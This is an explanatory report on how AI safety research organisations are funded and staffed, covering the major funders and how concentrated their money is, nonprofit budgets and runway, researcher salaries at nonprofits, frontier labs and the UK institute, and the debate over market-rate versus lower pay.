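# Hiring and operating costs of AI safety research organisations and how funders weigh them

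## Who does AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm. Much of it is technical. Researchers try to make systems follow their users' intentions (a problem called alignment), measure what systems can do, or work out what happens inside them. Others study the laws and institutions that could govern AI. All of them need salaries and somewhere to work, and many need a lot of computing power, so the amount of research depends on who will pay for these and on what terms.

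### The employers

Independent nonprofits get most of their money from donations. In the United States they must publish a tax return, the Form 990, so their costs are easier to study than those of other groups doing this research.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on a computer and, more recently, whether they might take actions that no human intended. It lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations. Frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) give it free use of their systems. But METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier lab employees. Redwood Research is a technical lab known for work on AI control, which is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is untrustworthy.

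In 2024 FAR.AI published 12 papers, ran a shared office in Berkeley for 40 to 50 members and passed on $1.46 million in grants to other researchers, according to its tax return, republished on Siviq. It also sells consulting to AI developers, but caps that income at 10% of revenue, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the four, is now only partly a research group. MIRI (2025) told its donors that it concentrated on technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and has since turned to warning the public about the race to build superintelligent AI.

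At universities, professors and their students do the research, usually with grants for specific projects. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic science, gave three Ohio State researchers $500,000 for AI safety work, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, judged that most academic groups focused on AI safety drew on the same philanthropic funders as the nonprofits.

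Governments run their own institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute also funds outside research. It has donated to METR and runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have also contributed.

The costs of safety teams inside frontier labs are the hardest to estimate, because companies do not publish accounts for them. The *Overview* guessed the size of the teams at four companies, multiplied by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover other expenses, which gave about $32 million a year. That estimate is now out of date because it assumed that Anthropic had 164 employees, and América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica* puts the number at 5,300.

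### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. It recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. The couple give largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Forbes India, the foundation held about $10 billion in late 2025, and Moskovitz had a separate personal fortune of $11 billion. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reported that it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, which spent $2.92 million in 2024.

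The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds in which part-time recommenders decide where the money should go. Its main funder has been Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, and Moskovitz joined for the main 2026 round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the fund's 2025 recommendations at about 86%. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, but it also runs its own funds.

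Manifund, an online grants platform, compiled funding amounts in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many are best guesses from public information, and the 2026 figures are projections as of 1 November.

| Funder | What it is | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and other donors | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
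| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for Europe and Asia | not listed | $100m |
| SFF | Grant rounds for Tallinn and Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant rounds with several donors | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
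| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation for academic science | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training group that makes small grants | about $0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor's fund | not listed | about $10m |
| Manifund | Open grants platform | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m |

Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own post because Manifund added up the public grant lists of two whole funds. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million deserves more caution because by November the foundation had not published a list of the AI safety grants it had described as nearly final in June.

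The table excludes most government money. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US research agencies, offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Little money has arrived yet from AI company staff. Anthropic's cofounders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

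### How concentrated the money is

Around the start of 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of all philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. Todd, who had just served as a recommender for SFF, added that groups that could get this money often relied on it for 80% of their funding.

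Manifund's amounts suggest an even higher share for 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the $566 million in the table, or 69% using its own narrower total instead of Manifund's. The share drops to about 54% in the 2026 projections, mostly because the OpenAI Foundation and other funders are growing so fast. These percentages are rough because some money is counted twice when one fund gives to another, and not all of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. But Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round in 2026, so a count by funder understates how much the field depends on one fortune.

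This dependence matters most to the groups that the big funder turns down. Todd wrote that Good Ventures had stopped supporting several categories of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and organisations tied to the rationality community, such as MIRI. He guessed that the groups it wholly or partly passed over could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high in the SFF round. Coefficient Giving has itself called its share concentrated and invited other donors to correct its blind spots.

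Not every group relies on Coefficient Giving. METR's published list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, but not Coefficient Giving. FAR.AI has a mix of funders, and those that committed $30 million to it in 2025 include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

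### What a nonprofit spends its money on

The audited accounts in MIRI's *Financial Statements* break down the $7.66 million that it spent in 2025.

| Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $3,864,457 | 50% |
| Contract services | $1,459,969 | 19% |
| Rent and occupancy | $483,304 | 6% |
| Employee benefits | $402,646 | 5% |
| Office expenses | $361,803 | 5% |
| Advertising | $350,309 | 5% |
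| Payroll taxes | $274,154 | 4% |
| Conferences | $165,612 | 2% |
| Depreciation | $142,947 | 2% |
| Travel | $113,601 | 1% |
| Insurance and other | $36,840 | under 1% |

Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes made up 59% of MIRI's spending in 2025. Contractors bring the share to 78%, if all contract services count as labour. But 2025 was an unusual year, because MIRI spent half its money on outreach and only 23% on research, and its advertising bill rose from $250 to $350,000. In 2024, when research took half the budget, employees accounted for 76% of spending, and employees and contractors together for 87%.

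MIRI's accounts have no line for computing, so they are a poor guide to the costs of groups that run experiments on large models. FAR.AI spent $8.6 million in 2024, but only 26% went to staff pay and benefits. Another 22% went to information technology, presumably in large part computing, and 17% to grants to others. METR falls between the two, with wages making up about half of the $8.2 million it spent in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. People are the largest expense at all three, but the idea that research costs are mostly salaries is much more accurate for theorists and writers than for experimenters.

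### Terms for reading the figures

Overhead is spending that supports the research but belongs to no single project, such as administration, rent and legal work. MIRI booked 26% of its 2025 spending as management and general costs, while FAR.AI booked 13% in 2024. Part of the gap arises because MIRI counted nearly all its rent as a management cost, while FAR.AI counted nearly all of its rent as a programme cost. FAR.AI had some justification for this, since its shared office is one of its programmes.

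The fully loaded cost of a researcher is everything an organisation spends to keep that person working for a year, including benefits, support staff, office and computing. According to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought, a small nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 on the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or about $317,000 each. Dividing the budget by the number of researchers alone would give a higher figure.

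The *Overview* suggests doubling gross salary for a rough estimate of total cost. It based this on total spending of 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood. In newer accounts, the ratio is 2.0 for both MIRI in 2025 and METR in 2024, but about 3.6 for FAR.AI in 2024, excluding its grants to others. Doubling therefore looks safe only where computing is a small expense or where, as at METR, AI companies provide much of the model use for free.

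Average cost is total spending divided by total staff, while marginal cost is the cost of adding one more person. Forethought also published an expansion budget of $5.1 million for 16.02 staff. The extra $1 million would pay for 3.09 more people, at about $324,000 each. Because the budgets are rounded to the nearest $100,000, the marginal cost could be between about $290,000 and $356,000, so it can't be distinguished from the average here. Donors can apply the same distinction to results. Marginal cost-effectiveness is the good that the next dollar would do, and a group with an excellent record may have no good use for another million. SFF once showed its marginal grants by listing the organisations that would have received more if it had given away another $5 million or $10 million.

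An organisation can spend general support as it sees fit, while a project grant pays for specified work. FAR.AI has received both from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $625,000 in general support (*FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, 2022) and recommended $645,750 for the expenses of several alignment projects under a named mentor.

Restrictions of this kind also affect runway, the time an organisation can keep going on the money it already has. FAR.AI ended 2024 with net assets of $22.5 million, enough for more than two and a half years at that year's rate of spending. But donors had restricted $14.8 million of it to particular purposes or periods, and the rest would have covered about eleven months. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* records that Redwood took in only $22,100 in 2024 and lived on its reserves. Its remaining $6.56 million of assets would have lasted a little over two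 years at that year's rate of spending. MIRI (2025) told donors that its goal was two years of reserves. It expected to start 2026 with $10 million and a budget of about $8 million, which gave it 15 months of runway. Raising its target of $6 million would have extended that to two years, but it raised just over $1.8 million.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant or the hire. If a donor gives $100,000 to a group whose budget Coefficient Giving would otherwise have filled, the group does the same research either way, and the gift frees $100,000 of Good Ventures' money for something else. A gift can also increase the amount a group takes from Good Ventures. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. If a group caps each funder's share at half, every dollar from another donor lets it accept about one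 more from Good Ventures.

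## What AI safety researchers are paid

In 2026, advertised pay for research on AI safety and security ranged from about £45,000 at a British research institute to $850,000 at a small nonprofit in California. A few nonprofits now offer base salaries as high as those at frontier labs. But the labs also give their staff shares, and at OpenAI the average share award is worth several times a researcher's salary.

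### Current pay by type of employer

Nonprofits that do similar work pay very different amounts. Redwood Research offers researchers at least $350,000, according to 80,000 Hours' job board page *Redwood Research*. FAR.AI's ad *Head of Engineering (Research)* listed $350,000 as the top of the normal range for the manager of its whole research team. Redwood offers an IT administrator $250,000 to $300,000, well above FAR.AI's advertised pay for research scientists. Pay at METR (2026) and at Transluce (*Research Scientist/Research Engineer*), a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, falls between Redwood's and FAR.AI's.

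FAR.AI's salary range for research scientists, $120,000 to $190,000, may be out of date. The job board Jobera still listed it in May 2026, but FAR.AI wrote the ad when it had just over 30 staff, and it now has more than 50. Another ad from that period, *Senior Research Engineer*, offered $150,000 to $250,000 and was still up in June. A November copy of a newer ad, *Research Engineer*, lists no salary.

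The UK government pays its AI safety researchers on a fixed scale. *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 job ad from the AI Security Institute, lists five levels, each combining a civil service base salary with a technical allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, according to the institute's *Careers*. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary, but contributes nothing on the allowance. At the top level, the pension contribution is about £21,600, which brings the total package to roughly £167,000.

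Pay at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gives a rough idea of what British university researchers earn. The institute offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a fixed-term post on AI for cyber defence, and the same for a permanent post advertised as *AI Security Research Scientist Applied Mathematics*. A researcher at the top of that range would gain nearly £14,000 by moving to the lowest level at the AI Security Institute.

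Frontier labs advertise base salaries and promise shares as well. In January 2026, Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 in its listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. By April the range for the same job was $350,000 to $500,000, according to a copy of the listing on the job board of Accel, an investor (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*). OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 in its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026). It offered the same range to a safety researcher on its Preparedness team, which studies severe risks from its models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*.

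OpenAI's visa applications for foreign staff show a wider salary range for research scientists of all kinds. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) lists these salaries and cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that OpenAI employees receive $1.5 million a year in stock on average.

| Type of employer | Employer and post | Annual pay before benefits | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Redwood, researcher | $350,000–$850,000 | November 2026 |
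| Nonprofit | METR, member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | June 2026 |
| Nonprofit | Transluce, research scientist or engineer | $250,000–$500,000 | June 2026 |
| Nonprofit | FAR.AI, senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 | June 2026 |
| Nonprofit | FAR.AI, research scientist | $120,000–$190,000 | May 2026, possibly older |
| Academic institute | Alan Turing Institute, AI security researcher | £45,505–£51,241 | April 2026 |
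| Government | AI Security Institute, research scientist or engineer | £65,000–£145,000 | September 2026 |
| Frontier lab | Anthropic, alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000 plus shares | April 2026 |
| Frontier lab | OpenAI, misalignment researcher | $295,000–$445,000 plus shares | April 2026 |
| Frontier lab | OpenAI, research scientists in visa filings | $245,000–$685,000 plus shares | 2025 filings |
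| Frontier lab | OpenAI, average stock award for all staff | about $1.5 million | 2025 |

At recent exchange rates, £145,000 is worth between $180,000 and $200,000. The best-paid technical staff at the UK institute therefore earn about the same as the top of FAR.AI's salary range for a research scientist, and much less than METR's starting salary.

Location may explain part of the difference in pay between the nonprofits. FAR.AI hires in most countries and sets pay partly by where people live, while METR wants its technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week.

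Benefits widen the gap a little. According to its *Careers* page, METR matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, or about $22,800 a year at the bottom of its salary range. FAR.AI matches up to 2%, or $3,800 on a salary of $190,000.

### How pay becomes public

Job postings are the most current source, but they give only a range and do not show where most people's pay falls within it. Some employers will also pay above the range. METR says it might pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more than its stated maximum, and FAR.AI makes a similar offer.

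Salary ads also go out of date quickly. METR offered research scientists up to $365,000 in May 2024. In December 2025 it offered up to $450,000 in *Research Stream Lead*, and by June 2026 its maximum for technical staff was $503,116. The bottom of the range rose even faster, by 81%, from $158,000 in an ad that was still up in April 2025 to $285,548 in June 2026. These ads were for somewhat different jobs, so the rise for any one job may have been smaller. METR was still using the June range in August 2026, in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

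A US nonprofit's Form 990 lists what named people actually earned, but it covers only officers, directors, trustees, key employees and the best-paid other staff, so most junior researchers do not appear. It also comes late, because a charity whose financial year ends in December can file as late as the following November. The public may not learn what such a charity paid in January 2025 until the end of 2026. METR's return for 2024 does not show most of the increase in its pay.

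The form can also mislead because it reports the money someone received during the year, even if that person worked only part of it. For example, OpenAI's return for 2016, when it was still purely a nonprofit, listed one researcher at more than $1.9 million and another, Ian Goodfellow, at more than $800,000 for part of a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*. Salaries and benefits accounted for more than $7 million of the $11 million that OpenAI spent that year. Its best-paid staff now work for the commercial side, so the nonprofit's return no longer shows what the lab pays.

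Visa filings provide some of the missing pay data. A US employer must report a salary when it hires a foreign worker on an H-1B visa, and OpenAI filed more than 160 new applications in 2025. The filings cover only foreign hires, exclude shares and bonuses, and do not separate people who work on safety from people who make the models more capable.

British company accounts include shares in staff costs. OpenAI's UK arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). But this average covers every kind of job, and a few very large awards could raise it far above what most staff receive.

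### Kidd's data from tax returns

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, collected pay data for 2019 to 2023 from many organisations in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. He scraped the figures from Form 990 tax returns in ProPublica's nonprofit database. MATS was reviewing its own salaries and wanted to know what similar employers paid.

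The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000. Kidd found that the data roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the salaries form a bell curve. Most salaries in such a distribution sit fairly close together, and a few are far higher. If the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

- the most common value is e^(μ − σ²)
- the median is e^μ
- the average is e^(μ + σ²/2)

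The median is therefore always higher than the most common value, and the average is higher still. For example, if σ were 0.4 and the most common value were $178,000, the median would be about $209,000 and the average about $226,000.

Kidd acknowledged that many people who earned less than $100,000 were missing, but thought this made little difference to the medians. A bigger problem is that the form asks for only the five best-paid employees beyond the leadership, so at a group with 50 staff, many people who earn well over $100,000 never appear. The $178,000 figure is therefore better evidence about directors and senior staff than about the typical researcher. It is also three years old.

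Some groups employ people through more than one legal entity. Kidd excluded OpenAI's nonprofit because it was not really an AI safety nonprofit and its highest earners worked for the company. Kidd included Open Philanthropy, although its highest earners probably worked for a separate company, so the data probably understate its top salaries.

The most puzzling result was how much pay for equivalent roles varied between organisations of similar size. Kidd gave Redwood and FAR.AI as an example and guessed that the variation came mainly from differences in funding, and perhaps also from inconsistent pay policies, but tested neither idea.

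The pay gap between Redwood and FAR.AI is still large. Redwood's minimum for a researcher is now 1.8 times the maximum FAR.AI last advertised for a research scientist. Funding could well explain the gap today, since Coefficient Giving's large 2026 grant to Redwood supports a much smaller staff than FAR.AI's. That grant can't explain the gap in 2023, which predates it.

### How organisations decide what to pay

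METR's policy is to offer base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". An older METR notice, still on its jobs page in 2026, compared its pay with Bay Area technology jobs, "excluding equity". Both comparisons exclude equity, but the newer one ties METR's salaries to those at a few companies where pay is rising quickly.

Other nonprofits deliberately pay less than industry. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, announced in 2021 that it paid industry salaries minus 30%. The same discount on OpenAI's salary range for misalignment researchers would give $206,500 to $311,500. This rule is simple to explain, but it works only if everyone agrees on what counts as industry pay. If stock counts, the rule would give about $1.3 million for an OpenAI researcher with an average stock award.

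FAR.AI has not published a salary formula. It says it aims to pay competitively, and it advises candidates for head of engineering to look elsewhere if they want shares or care about pay above all else.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, said during a 2023 hiring round that it wanted pay to be neither the main reason to join nor the main reason to leave. For each role it considered a candidate's "reasonable alternatives", such as other foundations, universities and high-end nonprofits. It left out finance and technology companies on the grounds that people mostly choose those jobs for the money. It used a salary survey of large foundations and aimed for the 75th percentile, the level that three quarters of comparable salaries fall below. It added a modest amount for staff in San Francisco and Washington.

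Open Philanthropy's way of setting pay worked badly for specialists in technical AI safety. Someone pointed out that researchers at AI safety nonprofits earned more than it was offering, and it agreed that the people it wanted to hire could reasonably take those jobs instead. It moderately raised the advertised pay for its technical safety roles and planned a separate pay scale for them.

The episode suggests that the choice of comparison group matters more than the target percentile. A funder can refuse to compete with frontier labs on pay and still follow their salaries upward if it benchmarks against nonprofits that do compete with them.

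Nonprofits can set pay by need instead of market rates. AIM, which helps people start new charities, mostly outside AI, changed its policy in 2026 so that staff propose their own salary according to what they need. The range for full-time staff in London is £40,000 to £90,000, and seniority, experience and performance do not affect pay. Average pay rose by about £10,000, and requests were well below the maximum. AIM does not need to recruit machine learning engineers, so its experience is weak evidence of whether an AI lab could do the same.

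### Why matching base pay still leaves a gap

The midpoint of METR's base salary range is $394,332, about $24,000 more than the $370,000 midpoint of OpenAI's range for misalignment researchers. But METR is a nonprofit, so it has no shares to give. If the shares OpenAI grants a candidate are worth more than about $24,000 a year to them, OpenAI pays more overall.

The stock awards are probably worth far more than that. With the average award of $1.5 million, a mid-range OpenAI researcher would make $1.87 million a year, or 4.7 times the METR salary. But that average covers all of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 staff, and nobody outside the company knows what a typical safety researcher gets. The table also shows the result for smaller awards.

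| Yearly value of shares | OpenAI pay including shares | Multiple of METR's salary |
|---|---|---|
| None | $370,000 | 0.9 |
| $300,000 | $670,000 | 1.7 |
| $750,000 | $1,120,000 | 2.8 |
| $1,500,000 | $1,870,000 | 4.7 |

Even an award worth a fifth of the company average would leave METR's researcher $276,000 a year behind.

OpenAI's average stock compensation of $1.5 million per employee is consistent with other figures. It implies a total of about $6 billion a year, and OpenAI's stock awards could have reached 46% of its revenue in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Together, these figures would put revenue at around $13 billion. The average is more than seven times what Google paid in 2003, the year before it went public, so OpenAI is an extreme case even among technology companies. Its average is therefore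 a poor estimate for other labs, whose awards may be much smaller.

OpenAI's British arm spent about £87.3 million on wages and £168 million on share awards in 2025, according to *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), a report published by the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网). That is an average of £794,000 in wages and £1.53 million in shares per employee. A rival that matched the wages but offered no shares would be offering about a third of the total. The top salary at the AI Security Institute, £145,000, is less than a fifth of OpenAI's average wages and a sixteenth of its average total pay.

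The £794,000 is also far above the base salaries that OpenAI advertises, which suggests that base pay understates what labs pay in cash. Bonuses may account for much of the difference. In August 2025 OpenAI gave some of its research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, a few of them worth millions, after Meta hired away more than 20 of its employees. A nonprofit that sets salaries from job ads would miss these payments too.

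Shares are worth less to an employee than the same amount of cash because their price can fall before the employee can sell them, and staff at a private company may have to wait years to sell. A cautious candidate might value $1.5 million in shares at half that or less. But an award's initial value excludes any later rise in the share price, and early employees of successful AI companies have made far more than their awards were first worth.

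Nonprofits could make up the difference in cash, but few could afford it for long. Raising each of METR's 25 technical staff from the middle of its salary range to $1.87 million would cost about $37 million a year in salary alone, 4.5 times METR's total spending in 2024. METR recently secured commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard, and the raises would use that up in less than two years.

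Redwood has done the most to narrow the gap by paying more cash. Its maximum of $850,000 is higher than any research scientist's base salary in OpenAI's visa filings, but less than half of what a mid-range OpenAI researcher with an average stock award would receive.

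## The argument over how much a nonprofit should pay

Some AI safety nonprofits now try to match the base salaries at frontier labs, while others deliberately stay well below them. They disagree partly about whether the people who accept lower pay are the most committed or just those who can afford it. They also disagree about cost, because higher offers to new hires often mean raising pay for all existing staff. Much of the published argument comes from the wider effective altruism movement, and some of it predates the recent jump in AI salaries.

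### The case for paying near market rates

Higher pay can attract people who share an organisation's aims but work elsewhere. *Considerations on Compensation*, a software engineer's response to Lightcone's 2021 pay policy, lists their reasons for not joining. Some have a mortgage or children in the Bay Area, and others want savings in case their plans change. Engineers may also lose future earnings, because time at a small nonprofit often helps a career less than time at a technology company. The essay makes an exception for groups that do large-scale machine learning research, so the loss of future earnings is probably small at the more technical safety labs.

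Low pay puts off experienced people most, according to *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, an older essay on effective altruist organisations. Such people have better-paid alternatives and are more likely to support a family. Leaders of these organisations said in 2018 that they were short of people with experience in management, operations, government and AI. Meanwhile, even very well-qualified junior applicants struggled to find jobs. Raising pay for senior posts would have made more sense than raising it for everybody.

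The charity incubator AIM paid all its staff between about £42,000 and £55,000 until 2026. At least three times in 18 months, it lost its preferred candidate over a difference of around £5,000 a year. When it surveyed staff in April 2026, 35% said they would be at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their pay stayed the same. The survey also found that 47% relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 88% were saving less than they wanted. AIM concluded that low pay had selected for people with savings, family money or a higher-earning partner, as well as for people who cared about the work.

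The survey percentages match 6, 8 and 15 people out of 17, so one or two different answers would have changed them noticeably. Staff also had a reason to overstate their difficulties in a survey about their own pay. The lost candidates are better evidence, since £5,000 is very little to save by losing a first-choice candidate.

But high pay doesn't guarantee enough good applicants. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers and that the problem was talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Under the *Framework*, an organisation is talent-constrained only if it cannot find people despite offering competitive pay. METR's base salaries are competitive, but its total pay probably isn't when compared with OpenAI's, which includes shares. Higher pay might therefore still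 help METR hire.

### The case for paying less

A low salary can screen out people who mainly want money. When Lightcone Infrastructure announced that it would pay 30% less than industry, one supporter argued that staff who don't care about the mission will pursue their own power, and that infighting ruins many institutions. This is a serious worry in research, where managers cannot easily check many of the choices staff make. A critic asked why Lightcone couldn't simply fire such people.

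Low pay is also an inaccurate screen for commitment. The *Framework* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who observed that some people need much more pay than others even when they strongly believe in the mission. A committed researcher with three children may turn down a salary that a less committed one without children accepts. Low pay can also screen out the most able candidates, who tend to have the best offers elsewhere.

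Another argument is that people should charge less for work they care about. A defender of Lightcone's policy gave the example of a landscaper who normally charges $100 an hour and has a neighbour who wants a hedge between their properties. The landscaper wants the hedge too, so a fair price would be below $100. Someone replied that if the hedge benefits many other people, they should together pay the full rate, and the landscaper can then choose whether to donate. The reply fits AI safety better, because almost all the benefit of the research goes to people other than the researcher.

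High pay can also keep people in the wrong job. The economist Seema Jayachandran, in *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, worried that GiveWell paid so much more than similar employers that staff would stay even when they thought they could do more good elsewhere. High pay could also discourage staff from disagreeing with their employer, since they would have more to lose. Sam Anschell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, replied that Coefficient Giving now offers a modest severance package to staff who leave voluntarily, and that several colleagues had left for lower-paying nonprofits.

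In AI safety, these "golden handcuffs" probably matter more for staff in operations, policy and grantmaking, who may have no other offer close to their current pay, than for technical researchers, many of whom could earn more at a frontier lab. Low pay can also trap people, because someone without savings cannot easily resign over a disagreement.

Low pay may also win donors' trust, because most donors cannot judge technical research themselves and may see a pay cut as a sign that the staff believe in it. A commenter on Jayachandran's post, who had worked for both nonprofits and funders, said that nonprofits hold salaries down partly because the highest ones appear on Form 990 and could scare donors away. *Considerations on Compensation* doubted that this should decide the matter, because a headline about a nonprofit paying engineers $300,000 would look about as bad to most readers as one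 about $500,000, and donors focused on long-term risks might even approve of market pay.

High salaries do draw public criticism. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, mocked METR for offering $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyber incidents. But the post mocked the salary only in passing and was mostly about METR's security lapses and its dependence on OpenAI for access and data. METR has raised plenty of money while advertising some of the highest salaries in the field, so its pay has evidently not deterred large donors. A group that relies on small donations from the public might be more vulnerable to such criticism.

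The simplest argument for low pay is that the same budget buys more research. A salary budget of $4 million covers 20 researchers at $200,000 or 16 at $250,000. The smaller team is better value only if its members are on average at least 25% more productive, or if the organisation couldn't find 20 good people at the lower salary.

### The cost of a pay rise

Suppose an organisation pays 20 staff $200,000 each and can attract five more only by offering $250,000. If it pays everyone equally, its salary bill rises from $4 million to $6.25 million. Of the extra $2.25 million, $1.25 million pays the new staff and $1 million covers raises for the existing staff. Each new hire therefore adds $450,000 to the bill, which is $200,000 more than their salary.

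In general, if n existing staff each get a raise of r, and the new salary w attracts k more people, the cost per added person is:

w + (n × r) / k

The result depends heavily on how many people the higher salary attracts.

| People attracted | Extra salary cost per year | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.5 million | $750,000 |
| 5 | $2.25 million | $450,000 |
| 10 | $3.5 million | $350,000 |
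| 20 | $6 million | $300,000 |

Raising pay costs the least for small organisations that are growing fast. If an organisation with five staff made the same offer to recruit five more, it would pay $300,000 for each new person.

The pay rise is worth paying if each new person adds more than $450,000 could achieve in its next best use. If the organisation can still find good people at $200,000, it could hire 11 of them for $2.25 million, so each of the five new people would have to be worth more than two ordinary hires. That is possible for a research lead who improves a whole team's work, but unlikely for most posts. If nobody suitable will come for $200,000, the alternative is to leave the money with donors, who could fund another group.

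Better retention lowers the cost per additional person. Suppose two of the 20 staff would leave without the pay rise and the organisation could not replace them. It would then have 18 people for $3.6 million without the rise, compared with 25 for $6.25 million with it. The extra $2.65 million would secure seven more people, at about $379,000 each.

Paying the higher salary only to new staff brings the cost of each hire back down to $250,000. But 20 existing staff would then earn $50,000 less than new hires doing the same job, and some might leave. In a 2017 survey of effective altruist leaders, about a third worried that they would have to raise existing salaries if they paid a new hire more, according to the *Framework*. Jayachandran described two nonprofits that wanted to hire someone from a better-paying funder. Matching the person's salary would have meant paying a new hire more than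 the supervisor, and their first choice wasn't enough better than the other candidates to justify raising many people's pay.

Separate pay scales for different jobs, like the one Open Philanthropy planned for its technical staff, are easier to defend because they stop a raise for machine learning engineers from spreading to the finance team. But they can leave a junior engineer earning more than an experienced operations manager, and they don't prevent a general rise in engineers' pay.

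Lightcone Infrastructure goes further and sets each person's salary at the same percentage below what they could earn in industry. In 2021 it expected salaries to start at $150,000 but was willing to pay $315,000 to someone who could earn $450,000 in industry. Colleagues who do equally useful work may therefore earn very different amounts, and the employer has to find out what each person could earn elsewhere. One commenter warned that candidates who collect job offers to prove their value might accept one. Lightcone's head thought this would be fine, because those who still joined would be more confident that they had chosen well.

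### Paying by need at AIM

AIM's switch to needs-based pay is another way to avoid raising everyone's pay. Staff work through a budget that AIM never sees, then request a single salary figure and give the main reasons, such as dependants, health or debt. AIM doesn't negotiate or question how people live. It accepts requests that fit the policy and that it can afford, and reviews salaries every April or when someone's circumstances change.

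In the April survey, 94% of AIM's staff supported paying by need. Paying by need is less common at other charities. When Animal Charity Evaluators asked charities what mainly influenced their choice of pay policy, 25% mentioned individual needs and 40% mentioned matching market rates.

People outside AIM warned that everyone would ask for the maximum of £90,000. The actual average rise was about £10,000, or £200,000 a year for a staff of 20. Raising all 20 from the old median of £49,000 to the maximum, so that someone with very high needs could join on equal terms, would have cost £820,000 a year.

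These savings may shrink. AIM's current staff were all able to accept the old salaries, but AIM expects many future hires to ask for more. The policy only began in 2026, so it is too early to know whether AIM will stop losing its preferred candidates. Some people will find it unfair that a colleague with debts or children earns more for the same work.

### Forgone salary as a hidden donation

Someone who could earn $300,000 elsewhere but works for a nonprofit at $150,000 is, in a sense, donating $150,000 a year. The nonprofit's accounts don't show this contribution, so the research looks cheaper than it is.

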